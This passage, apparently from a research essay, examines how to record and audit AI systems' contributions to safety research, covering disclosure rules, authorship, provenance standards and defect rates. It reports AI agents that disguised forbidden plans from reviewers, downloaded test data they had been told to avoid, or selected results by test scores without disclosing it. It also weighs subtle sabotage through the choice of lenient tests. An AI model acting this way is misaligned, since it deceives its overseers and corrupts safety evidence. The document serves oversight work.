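Conferences could guard against this loss by asking authors to show that they understand their papers, for example by explaining them in a short video. A video takes little effort to make and would give some evidence that a person understands the paper, which the text alone no longer does. But an author could read out an AI-written explanation. Live questions would be a harder test, particularly for a safety experiment, where a reviewer could ask which runs the team left out or what result would have changed its conclusion.

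### Can people manage without this knowledge?

One reason for optimism is that AI can explain its own work at any length, as often as anyone asks. In the experiments on learning, people who asked for explanations often did well without AI afterwards, though they may have been the more motivated ones. Explanations are a good way to rebuild project knowledge if people take the time to read them. They are less useful for finding mistakes, because a model that misunderstood what counts as deception when it wrote a scoring program will probably repeat the mistake when it explains the program.

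People could also use the time AI saves them to check the work. Suppose a researcher takes 20 hours to build an experiment and 5 to check it, and AI cuts the building time to 2 hours. If the researcher still does one experiment in those 25 hours, 23 are left for checking. If the researcher does five, each gets 3 hours of checking instead of 5.

Anthropic's staff seem to have moved in the second direction. They reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of tasks but producing considerably more, and estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. Anthropic could not tell where the saved time went. More than half of those surveyed used Claude for debugging every day, so they were also handing over some of the checking. Saved time will narrow the oversight gap only if teams limit the new work they take on.

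Another argument is that people already rely on things they don't fully understand. Few programmers know how a compiler turns their code into machine instructions. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that some accepted proofs are too long for any one mathematician to absorb. Nguyen thinks groups of mathematicians can work out what AI proofs mean, as they already do with proofs written by people.

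Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. Knowledge of the subject mattered more. Across all kinds of session, novices at the task succeeded 15% of the time, and people with at least intermediate expertise 28–33%. Safety researchers may therefore be able to give up some coding skill if they keep a good understanding of the experiments. However, Anthropic counted passing tests or the user's approval as signs of success, and a user who can't see a fault may approve faulty work.

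Compilers and long proofs are a weaker comparison for project knowledge and theory. Specialists understand how a compiler works, and huge numbers of programmers would notice if it often failed. The mathematicians who built a very long proof understood its parts, even if nobody held all of it in mind. But an agent's experiment may run only once, and there may be nobody who understands any part of it. It would be reasonable to require that each study supporting a safety assessment have at least one named person who can explain how the experiment worked and why its result should hold outside the test.

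## What would a record of each contribution contain?

The person responsible for an experiment needs to know what the AI systems did in it, and so does anyone who checks that person's account of it. Outsiders currently learn this mainly from authors' disclosures, and each venue sets its own rules for what those must include.

### Disclosure rules in 2026

arXiv, the website where most machine-learning researchers post their papers before review, treats a language model like any other research instrument. Its *Policy for authors’ use of generative AI language tools* requires authors to report significant use, in as much detail as their subject normally expects for methods. In May 2026, FlowingData (2026) reported a penalty for carelessness. If a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check a model's output, they face a one-year ban. The ban targets faults such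 as incorrect references, so it gives authors a reason to check AI output but little extra reason to disclose it.

Disclosure rules at the large machine-learning conferences range from lenient to strict. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to describe AI use only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, and exempts editing and basic help with code. Under that rule, a safety paper could arguably omit any mention of an agent that wrote all the scripts in the usual way. ICML encourages authors to explain notable uses but does not require it. For 2026 submissions, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form.

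ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 is more detailed. Every paper must have a section on AI use, which does not count towards the page limit. Authors must disclose any use of AI for 12 listed tasks, including designing experiments, implementing methods, cleaning data and interpreting results. The policy only recommends disclosure for another 16, including drafting text and suggesting experimental parameters. Disclosure is required for "implement methods" but only recommended for "create or edit software code", although an agent often does both in the same session.

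A few journals can ask for evidence of how AI was used. One biology journal's policy, reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading*, lets editors request an author's prompts and the model's outputs. The journal may also retract a paper if it discovers undisclosed AI use.

### How often authors comply

The best recent counts come from mathematics. Abrishami found that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). De Bie (2026) read all 152 new preprints in two branches of mathematics from one week in September (*On AI statements in mathematics papers*). Of these, 40% disclosed some AI use, 4% stated that the authors had used none, and 56% had no statement.

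The increase probably reflects both more use and more willingness to admit it. De Bie requested a statement for each of the 152 papers, and several authors promised to add one, which would raise the disclosure rate without any change in how they worked. He thinks the true rate of use is higher than the disclosure rate. Disclosure also varies greatly between subjects. In astronomy, fewer than 1% of papers from 2025 had a statement.

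Authors may also admit to using AI but understate how much. The position-paper track at NeurIPS allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and authors had to declare what they had used. A detector flagged at least half of the text in about 600 submissions. NeurIPS rejected 22 of these because their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. It rejected or queried only 301 papers overall, so most authors with that much flagged text must have declared some use. Many of them had probably gone well beyond copy-editing.

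ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference caught 506 reviewers breaking rules on LLM use that they had explicitly accepted. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The count of 506 is a minimum, because the hidden phrases ICML used to detect violations miss many of them.

### The authorship dispute

Mathematicians also disagree about whether an AI system that did the work should be listed as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, holds that specific authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. According to The Next Web, it asks mathematicians to disclose all use of AI tools and not to list AI systems as authors. Thousands of mathematicians have signed it.

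AI companies handle authorship differently. The Computational Complexity blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had made the result possible, not just the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Anthropic lists Claude as the author of its mathematics papers.

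Most publishers agree with the declaration, because an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. NeurIPS and ICML bar AI systems from authorship, and ICLR requires a human author even if a model did all the research. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, is stricter about credit and would give people none for any part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if they did that part by hand.

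Readers have traditionally used the author list to find out who did the work and who will answer for it. If an AI system did most of the work, these are different parties. A paper that lists Claude shows where the result came from but leaves readers nobody to question about a mistake, while one that lists only people hides the largest contributor. In safety research, knowing who will answer for the result matters more, so it makes sense to keep the author list human and describe the AI's part in a separate record. That record can show exactly what Claude did without settling whether Claude deserves credit.

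### The limits of a statement about a whole paper

In the invented paper from the first section, an AI system wrote most of the code and chose which failed runs to throw out. Under ICLR's sample wording, the researchers could truthfully write that they used AI tools to implement methods, clean the dataset and interpret results, and that they reviewed all AI-assisted work. The same statement would fit a paper in which AI only renamed the columns of a spreadsheet and suggested a clearer sentence about the results. It doesn't identify the model or the affected figures, or specify whether "reviewed" means that somebody repeated the analysis or glanced at a chart.

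Vague statements are also hard to count. Abrishami found that 6% of mathematics preprints in August credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A month later, De Bie found that 35% of his sample used AI for the mathematics itself. The two counts used different samples and different categories, and whoever reads the statements has to decide which category a phrase such as "AI assisted with the proofs" belongs in.

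De Bie advises authors to disclose which models they used, which theorems or sections the models helped with, and whether the models explored ideas, wrote proofs or checked them. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures. His disclosure for that essay names GPT-5.6 Sol and lists four uses, including reminding him of words he could define but not recall.

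Guo would normally have authors describe what the tools did without naming the product, to avoid advertising it. But in safety research, the model's name is part of the evidence, because a reader who knows that the same model carried out ten studies will trust their agreement less.

Kretschmer could probably list his uses of AI from memory, but a safety team whose agents have worked through hundreds of sessions would have to record each contribution as it happens. Other fields have already developed most of what such a record needs.

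### Contributor roles and PROV

Many journals already use a list of 14 contributor roles called CRediT, which became an American national standard in 2022. The roles include conceptualization, methodology, software, formal analysis, validation and writing the original draft. Each author has one or more roles, and a journal may also ask whether the author's contribution was leading, equal or supporting.

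CRediT provides a shared vocabulary for records, and its "validation" role shows who checked the work. But it describes people's roles in a paper as a whole. If the invented paper listed its lead author under "formal analysis", readers couldn't tell that an AI system had discarded the runs. Adding AI systems to the list would help only a little, because a model listed under "formal analysis" might have drawn one chart or made every analytical choice.

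PROV can describe individual steps. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it in 2013. It has three basic parts:

- An **entity** is a thing, such as a dataset, a script or a chart.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time, and uses or produces entities.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent".

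In the invented paper, the raw transcripts are an entity. Excluding failed runs is an activity that uses the transcripts and a script to produce a smaller set of transcripts. A later activity uses this smaller set to produce the main chart. The AI system is the agent for the exclusion, and PROV can also record that it acted on behalf of a particular researcher.

A computer can follow these links back from the chart to every dataset, script and model that contributed to it, or forward from the exclusion to every result that relied on it. But PROV doesn't specify how finely to divide the work. A team could comply with the standard by describing its entire project as one activity, and readers would learn no more than from an ordinary disclosure.

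### Labels in code

Most programmers already record the history of their code in Git, a version-control program that stores each set of changes as a "commit" with an author, a date and a message. The message can end with a line naming a co-author, and Claude Code has added such a line for Claude by default. Git can also find the commit that last changed any line of code.

A label on a commit is fairly crude. If a person writes 20 lines and an agent writes 200, a single co-author label covers all 220. Teams often combine many small commits into one before adding them to the main codebase, which makes the labels even less precise. A program that only tidies the spacing can also be recorded as the last author of every line it changes.

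In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, proposed a more precise format called Agent Trace. It marks ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can add the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the code. It can also store a fingerprint of each range, so that software can recognise the code if somebody moves it. The proposal leaves open what should happen when programmers merge or rearrange version histories. It also doesn't cover the quality of the code or whether anyone checked it.

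Code labels are most useful for routine engineering. In the invented paper, they would show that the AI system wrote 4,600 of the 5,000 lines. They could miss a choice about which runs to keep, because that choice may not change any code.

### Signed build records

Software companies have a related problem, which is showing users that a downloaded program came from the published source code and that nobody tampered with it on the way. A security standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses this with a signed record of how a computer built the program.

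The record relies on fingerprints and digital signatures. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The build service lists the fingerprint of the finished program, the source code, the build instructions and the other software used, and signs the list.

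SLSA's levels depend on how hard the record is to forge. At the first level, a record only has to exist. At the second, the service that runs the build must generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that a malicious step cannot forge the record. An AI company could similarly have a separate system log and sign what each research agent does.

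Software builders can often repeat a build and check that they get an identical program, but a language model may answer differently the second time, so the record has to store the output itself. A signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the agent's analysis was correct.

### Mini-papers in the alignment experiment

The agents that trained bad habits out of small models produced something close to a contribution record. They made far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required a "mini-paper" for each one before training began. It had to describe the method, cite at least five related works, and declare any outside models or benchmark data used in training.

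In one example, the agent proposed a way to reduce sycophancy. It would challenge a model's first answer with a line such as "Are you sure?", generate one reply that keeps the answer and one that gives in, and then train the model to make the first kind of reply more likely. The mini-paper gives the training formula, the learning rate and the source of the questions, and states that the method used no outside models or benchmark data.

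The system froze the text under a fixed identifier before the AI monitors checked the code. A method passed this check only if its text was accurate and included every detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval covered only that version of the code, so the method needed approval again if the agent changed it. The evaluator scored only approved code, and the system published the text unchanged alongside the results.

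Medical researchers similarly register the plan for a trial before enrolling patients. In both cases, nobody can later pretend that an unexpected result was what they set out to find. Because the agents wrote a mini-paper for every attempt, readers can also see that the best method was one of about 150.

The main weakness of the mini-papers is that the agents wrote them. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 methods, eight of which involved attempts to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. One agent planned to imitate a sycophancy test and defend this as "a generic pressure pattern". Comparing the mini-paper with the code makes it harder to get a false description past the reviewer, but an honest-looking description can accompany code that subtly breaks a rule. Mini-papers also stop before the results, so they don't cover the analysis of those results or any human review.

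### A sample entry

A full contribution record would continue through the analysis. The entry below covers the discarded runs in the invented paper, which compares a model's behaviour with and without clues that it is being tested. All the entry's details are made up, and it shows only the first four characters of each fingerprint.

| Field | Entry 14: exclude failed runs |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Model M, release 3.1, in agent software 2.0, 4 September |
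| Instructions | "Exclude runs that failed for technical reasons, and give a reason for each." Full conversation stored |
| Inputs | 400 transcripts (7c1e); exclusion script from entry 11 (d204) |
| Output | List of 40 excluded runs, with reasons (b90a) |
| Human edits | Researcher B restored 3 runs, leaving 37 excluded (51f8) |
| Review | Researcher B read 10 of the 40 excluded transcripts and none of the 360 others |
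| Later results that rely on it | Main comparison (entry 17); the paper's abstract; one section of a safety assessment |

The review field is the most informative because it reveals a problem that "We reviewed all AI-assisted work" would have hidden. Researcher B restored three of the ten transcripts, so if those ten were typical, about nine of the 30 unread ones were also wrongly excluded. Ten transcripts are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that someone should read the rest.

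The exact release matters because companies update models without changing their names. The two fingerprints in the middle rows let a reader compare the AI system's list with the edited one and see what the person changed.

Nobody can fill in the last field when the step takes place, because the later results don't exist yet. If the original entry is frozen, nobody can add them afterwards. Instead, each later entry lists the fingerprints of its own inputs. Entry 17 would list 51f8, and a program could search for that fingerprint to find everything built on the exclusion. The search fails if someone pastes the numbers into a spreadsheet by hand without making an entry.

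### Mixed text and absorbed ideas

Some contributions have no clear author. Suppose an AI system writes "The method reduces deception in all models tested" and a researcher changes "all" to "most". Seven of the eight words are still the AI system's, but the researcher has changed the claim. NeurIPS tested its detector on 12 kinds of AI use, including "hybrid revision", in which a person and an AI system edit the same passage in turn. Giving such a passage an AI share of 60% or 70% would be falsely precise.

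Storing successive versions avoids the need to choose a number. For 123 suspect papers, NeurIPS asked for a version history that marked the draft before AI use, the draft just after the most substantial AI edits, and the final submission. Authors had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked them. An author who kept no early version can't honestly produce one when asked. NeurIPS expects this kind of audit trail to become a default. Similarly, ICLR has its 2027 reviewers file an initial report without AI, and treats a substantial mismatch with the final review as misrepresentation.

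Ideas are harder to trace than text. One mathematician told De Bie that AI had found a link between two of the mathematician's own works, a PhD thesis and another paper, so the idea came partly from each of them. A researcher may also pick up a suggestion from a chatbot, forget it, and weeks later think of it again as their own.

Even a complete written record may not show where an idea came from. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the best human idea and the best agent method for the deception habit shared a central mechanism, training the model to give its own honest answer under pressure, and cited some of the same earlier papers. The Leiden Declaration warns that models often fail to cite the human work they draw on, so an entry that credits an idea to "Model M" may omit an earlier author. Recording which papers and conversations the researcher or agent consulted is more realistic than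 naming an idea's originator.

### Lost labels and self-written records

Labels often disappear when people copy text or code. If a researcher pastes code from a chat window into a file, the editor may treat it as typed by hand. A fingerprint can identify code that somebody moved without changing, but renaming one variable breaks the match. Anthropic has this problem on a larger scale, since its tools miss some of the code that Claude writes.

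The default label therefore affects the totals. Suppose a project has 1,000 lines, of which the software labels 700 as AI-written and 100 as human, and 200 have lost their labels. If the software counts unlabelled lines as human, the AI share is 70%. If it counts them as unknown, the share is between 70% and 90%, which is less precise but more accurate. Agent Trace's "unknown" category allows for this.

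A more serious problem is that an AI system writing its own record could hide something by leaving out a step or giving a false reason for one. An outside logger can prevent some of this by capturing the files the system opened, the commands it ran and the outputs it produced, but it can't capture why the system made a choice. The reasons in the sample entry's output, for example, come from the model, and a person can check them only by reading the transcripts. Marking each field as logged, written by the AI system or written by a person would help readers judge how far to trust it.

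### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A record of who checked what also shows how staff spend their time. If a manager can see that Researcher B read only ten transcripts, the entry might count against B in a performance review, which would give B a reason to exaggerate the number. Replacing names with codes protects B somewhat, though in a small team everyone may know who B is. Chan and colleagues suggest that individual privacy could be a reason to share some measures only with outside auditors or key government officials.

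The same arrangement could protect trade secrets. An agent's instructions may reveal an unreleased training method, and companies would not want competitors to read them. Some of the mathematicians who replied to De Bie refused even to name the model they had used. Chan and colleagues also propose that companies report some figures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public.

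A company could publish a fingerprint of each entry on the day it makes the entry and keep the contents private. An auditor who later reads the entry can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that nobody has rewritten it. The company should add a random string to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise an outsider could guess short contents and test each guess against the published fingerprint. The fingerprints would not help an auditor detect contributions that the company never recorded.

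The time a record takes depends mostly on the fields that people have to fill in, because software can log the model, inputs and outputs automatically. If the invented project had 300 logged steps and a person spent five minutes describing the edits and review for each, the descriptions would take 25 hours. Limiting them to the six research decisions and 14 other steps behind the main result would take an hour and 40 minutes. Whoever chooses the 14 steps could leave out one that later turns out to matter, so the automatic log is worth keeping for all 300.

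Chan and colleagues rate tracking the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as one of the more feasible measures for companies. Reviewing afterwards how well oversight worked takes the most effort of the oversight measures they propose. A safety team with limited time could start by recording the steps that feed directly into a safety assessment. It should start recording before the project begins, so that early versions and conversations aren't lost.

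## What would such a record catch, and what would it miss?

A contribution record takes time to keep, so it is worth keeping only if it helps people find faults sooner or find faults they would otherwise miss. Much of its value comes from showing where limited checking would be most useful.

### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, describe an oversight gap between the checking that research needs and the checking it gets. The gap can widen when AI systems make more errors, produce more output or take part in higher-stakes decisions, because the research then needs more checking. It can also widen when a company does less checking. Even a company with skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools may skip reviews to save time or money.

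Suppose a safety team produces 120 results a week, each result needs half an hour of review, and the team has 40 hours a week for reviewing. The results need 60 hours of review, so the team is 20 hours short. If agents double the output and review time stays the same, the shortfall grows to 80 hours. An AI tool that cut each review to 15 minutes would bring it back to 20, provided that reviewers using it catch as many faults as before.

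Hours are a crude unit, because someone can spend half an hour on a review and notice nothing. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automation and its effects, and recommend using several together. Software could track how researchers divide their time between tasks such as writing code, directing agents and reviewing AI output, although it would miss the thinking they do away from a screen. Staff could also fill in a short survey whenever the company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run or releasing a model. They would report what checks people made, and whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. Some staff might understate AI's part to protect their reputations.

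The closest measure of the gap is the defect rate of AI-produced work, sorted by how thoroughly a person reviewed it. For a random sample of code changes, analyses and training logs, the company would note what kind of review each one had, whether AI helped with the review, how serious any defects were, and whether someone found them during the review, before use or only after use. This requires contribution records or something like them. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if defects became more common while AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions.

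### Recalling a faulty model's work

Suppose a company finds that one release of its model sometimes drops failed runs when it analyses data, which makes the systems under test look safer. The current safety assessment relies on 400 results. Without a record, the company would have to recheck them all or rely on each team's memory. With a record, the company can search and find that 240 results involve the faulty release, and that in 60 of these the model did the analysis and no person repeated it. Staff should recheck those 60 first. At four hours each, this would take 240 hours, compared with 1,600 for all 400.

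The other 180 are less urgent. In some, the model only edited text, and in others a person had already redone the analysis. Redoing the analysis counts only if the person analysed the raw data independently, because rerunning the model's script would reproduce the fault.

Staff also need to trace where the 60 results were used. If 25 of the 160 results that the model never touched took numbers from the 60, those 25 could be wrong too. Staff can wait to check them until they know which of the 60 have changed.

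In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report a real recall on a small scale. They built a research system that saves checkpoints of its code, data and findings as it works, and asked it to predict how mutations affect proteins. They told it not to download the test data, but an AI auditor found that it had done so and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers went back to the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and repeated the work from round 6. A second audit found no further access to the test data. Another company's system also retrieved answers from the internet during the same task, and the researchers excluded it from the comparison.

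### Comparing defect rates

A company might want to know how much careful review improves AI-written analyses. Suppose it takes 200 analyses that a person only skimmed and 200 that a person redid, and has independent checkers examine all of them to the same standard. They find defects in 6% of the first group (12 analyses) and 2% of the second (4). The difference is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of

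√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.0195

or 1.95 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.2 to 7.8 points. Careful review might therefore prevent almost no defects or nearly eight in every hundred analyses. This formula is also rough when there are only 16 defects, and an exact test would not quite rule out chance at the usual 5% level. To measure the difference to within 1 point, the company would need about 2,900 analyses in each group.

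Teams probably send their riskiest work for careful review, which would make careful review look less effective than it is. A larger sample would not remove this bias, but the company could avoid it by choosing at random which analyses to redo.

Comparing AI and human work is also difficult because, as Chan and colleagues point out, existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors, which could make AI-written work look better than it is. Companies may disagree about what counts as a review or a defect, especially in a scientific paper, where faults can take years to appear. A defect rate is therefore more useful for following one company over time than for ranking companies.

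### Overlapping evidence and the choice of audits

A record can also help an assessor judge whether several studies are independent. Suppose 20 studies report that a model is honest, and a search of the record shows that 14 of them used the same model judge. The assessor can then have people rescore a sample from the 14 to see whether the finding holds. The record shows where to look for a common cause of error, but it can't show on its own how strongly the studies' errors are correlated. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for panels of AI reviewers, under which agents that share a model or training data would not count as independent confirmation.

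Auditors can use the same links to choose what to check. A step that feeds 12 results and has a 5% chance of being wrong would spoil 0.6 results on average, while a step that feeds one result and has a 10% chance would spoil 0.1. The first is more worth checking, even though it is less likely to be wrong. These probabilities would be guesses at first, but defect rates from earlier samples would improve them.

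Amazon has used a simpler rule that depends only on where code came from. After outages on its site, it required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change, according to a briefing note quoted by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The rule is easy to apply, but it requires the same approval for a corrected code comment as for a rewritten payment system.

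Some audits should be random. If auditors check only the work that a rule marks as risky, an AI system or a researcher who learns the rule can avoid being audited. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* suggests having people inspect a random sample of cases that look uncontroversial. Random checks also let auditors estimate the overall defect rate, which they can't do with targeted checks.

The same paper models how much auditing it would take to change researchers' behaviour. Authors choose between work designed to win acceptance and more uncertain work that explores new ideas. Reviewers either check carefully or judge by surface signs. If a share y of reviews is superficial, then with the paper's illustrative numbers the advantage to authors of seeking acceptance is

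−0.1 + 0.4y

so they prefer it once y is above 0.25. Now suppose auditors carefully assess a share a of the papers. Authors then face superficial review only (1 − a)y of the time. If all ordinary reviews are superficial, auditors must cover more than 75% of papers before seeking acceptance stops paying.

Few institutions could audit that much. The figure depends on invented numbers, and the only penalty in the model is a lower chance of acceptance. A harsher penalty would reduce the amount of auditing needed. Still, a company that audits 5% of its research shouldn't assume that the other 95% will improve as a result.

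### Experiments with logs and code

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (PNAS, October 2026), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether logs and code help an auditor find flaws in automated research. They asked two automated research systems to work out hidden rules for sorting strings of coloured shapes. The task was invented, so the systems could not have seen it in training, and the researchers could change the data to test for particular flaws.

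To test how the systems choose which experiment to report, the researchers took five candidate experiments and reversed their scores on the final test, so that the one with the worst development results had the best final score. A sound system would ignore the final scores, because choosing by them makes lucky results look like real ones. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 never chose the candidate with the worst development results before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Both systems also sometimes replaced the dataset or used only part of it without mentioning this in the paper. Someone who reads only the finished paper is unlikely to notice either problem.

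The researchers then asked a language model to judge whether each project contained a particular flaw. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it saw only the paper, and 81.5% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. In the 2025 version of the study, the figures were 51.4% and 74.0%, and the results varied by type of flaw.

| Flaw | Caught from the paper alone | Caught with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
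|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 30% |

The false alarms would be a serious burden in practice. If one project in ten had a flaw, an auditor with these overall rates would flag about 78 flawed projects and 270 sound ones out of every 1,000, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right. The auditor also had instructions describing what each flaw looks like. Some flaws rarely occurred naturally, so the researchers inserted them by hand and, for leaked test data, changed the logs to match. The study is good evidence that complete and accurate logs expose known kinds of flaw, but much weaker evidence that they expose unfamiliar ones.

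Queen and colleagues' study, published in November 2026, suggests that how a record is organised also matters. They took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems and falsified 25 to make the results look better. AI auditors then looked for the false claims using each system's working records. Their F1 score combines the share of false claims they found with the share of their accusations that were right, with a maximum of 1. The best auditor scored 0.965 with the new system's linked records and 0.268 without any records.

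Auditors did worse with the records of the other two systems, one of which kept notebooks and the other a folder of logs and files. These records often contained the evidence, but it was hard to find. In one case, the falsified report left out a warning that the same data was used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

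In a second experiment, eight people each had an hour to find errors in an AI-written paper. Four had only the paper and its code. They reported 21 problems, one of which matched an error the researchers had planted. The other four also had the full records and an AI auditor they could question. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The gap is large for such a small study, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the AI auditor. The researchers were also testing their own system. And the planted errors were misstatements of what was in the code or logs, so the records were bound to contain the evidence.

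The effort needed to find the evidence also matters. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that independent evaluators of the energy-saving experiment by Sakana's first system spent hours tracing code and logs to work out what it had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research. The paper proposes that research should count as auditable only if checking it takes far less effort than producing it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that records should link every claim to the evidence for it, and that a log of prompts and tool calls is not enough.

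Such links reduce errors but don't eliminate them. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that tracks the sources, code and experiments behind each conclusion. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims still didn't match their evidence, depending on the task and the kind of evidence, although three comparison systems did worse every time. The system that wrote 166 papers also linked its central claims to experiments before it started writing. Yet Tang and colleagues found that reviewers with access to the code and logs reported integrity problems in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a paper the lowest rating. They reported such problems in 2% of the reviews that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. The logs may have helped reviewers find these problems, but reviewers may also have looked harder at papers they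 already thought were bad.

### What a good record would miss

Records can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose every team tests for deception by asking a model direct questions, but the model deceives people only when it works as an agent. The safety assessment would be wrong even if every entry in the record were accurate and every reviewer careful. Someone could search the record and find that all the tests used direct questions, but only if they thought to check for that.

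People and AI systems can also make false entries. A busy researcher might record that they redid an analysis when they only glanced at it. This becomes more likely if managers or regulators judge a team by its share of reviewed work. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, describe the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which people who know how they are assessed start to pursue the measure instead of the goal behind it. Time data can expose crude cases, such as someone who claims to have redone 40 analyses in an afternoon. A more dependable check is to have a second person redo a few of the analyses marked as reviewed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research, similarly argues that records are useful for an audit only if an independent person can use them to reproduce the run.

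A deliberate saboteur may not need to falsify anything. An agent testing whether a model hides its abilities might choose, from several reasonable tests, the one the model is most likely to pass. The agent could give a sensible reason for the choice, run the test correctly and report the result honestly. Its report would then match the record, unlike the false claims in Queen and colleagues' experiments. Even with transcripts of whole projects, the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' study struggled to spot an expert's sabotage.

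Records from many projects might show a pattern that a record from one project can't. If an agent chose the more lenient of two equally good tests in 16 of 20 projects, that would be unlikely to be chance, since an agent with no preference would choose the lenient test at least that often only about 0.6% of the time. But an innocent habit, such as choosing the test that takes less compute, could produce the same pattern, so the result would only be a reason to investigate. The records could also miss an agent that sabotaged a single crucial study, because one study wouldn't create a pattern.

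### Objections to tracking

The objection that people should judge research by its content, regardless of who or what produced it, is right when they can check the content fully, as with a proof that a computer has verified. But nobody can fully check 400 results, so people need a way to decide which to check. When they find a fault, they also need to know which other results may share it. The record would work like a medicine's batch number, which a pharmacist can use to find which pills to take off the shelf when one turns out to be bad, even though it doesn't show whether a particular pill is good.

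Another objection is that labels are of little use once AI has a part in nearly everything, which is a good argument against a simple "AI-assisted" label. If 380 of the 400 results involved AI, searching for that label would remove only 20 of them from a recall. But a search for results where one particular model release did the analysis and nobody repeated it would still narrow the list to 60. As AI does more of the work, it becomes more useful to record the model's version and the amount of human checking.

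Tracking might also give people a reason to hide their use of AI, if colleagues think less of AI-assisted work or if it has to go through an extra review. A junior engineer at Amazon could avoid waiting for a senior colleague's review by not mentioning the AI. At ICML 2026, some reviewers agreed not to use AI, but far more of their reviews showed signs of it than their survey answers suggested.

This is a serious problem for self-reported disclosures and a smaller one for records that software makes automatically, though people could still move work to a personal account. Companies can reduce the incentive to hide AI use by basing extra review on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone has checked the work, regardless of whether a person or an AI system did it. They could also keep the record out of performance reviews. Neither step would remove the stigma completely, so estimates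 of AI use from these records will probably be too low wherever people can avoid the logging.

### Who should hold the records

Only AI companies can log their agents' work as it happens, so they have to keep the full records. But they also have reasons to make the results look good. Chan and colleagues warn that a company that fears government intervention might understate how much research it has automated, and suggest that independent organisations check its figures or collect the data themselves.

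An outside assessor needs to search the record, choose a sample of results without the company's help and see the material required to reproduce them, but it doesn't need a copy of everything. If the company picked the sample, it could steer the assessor towards its best work. The assessor would also need the right to publish the most informative evidence, much of which Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment.

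Governments could manage with less detail. The confidential reports that Chan and colleagues recommend could cover AI use in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. METR's *AI action plan comment* asks the US government to measure how far leading developers have automated their research and how much they rely on AI. Complete records would give governments many trade secrets to protect and more material than their staff could read.

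More data may not settle the larger arguments about automation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they may interpret the same indicators differently. It still recommends better access to them. Contribution records also help people answer narrower questions, such as which results to recheck, without having to agree on how fast AI will advance.

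### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing AI systems' work inside companies. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that a large developer describe how it manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company could meet this requirement by describing its monitoring in general terms. The law doesn't require it to record which parts of a safety assessment AI produced.

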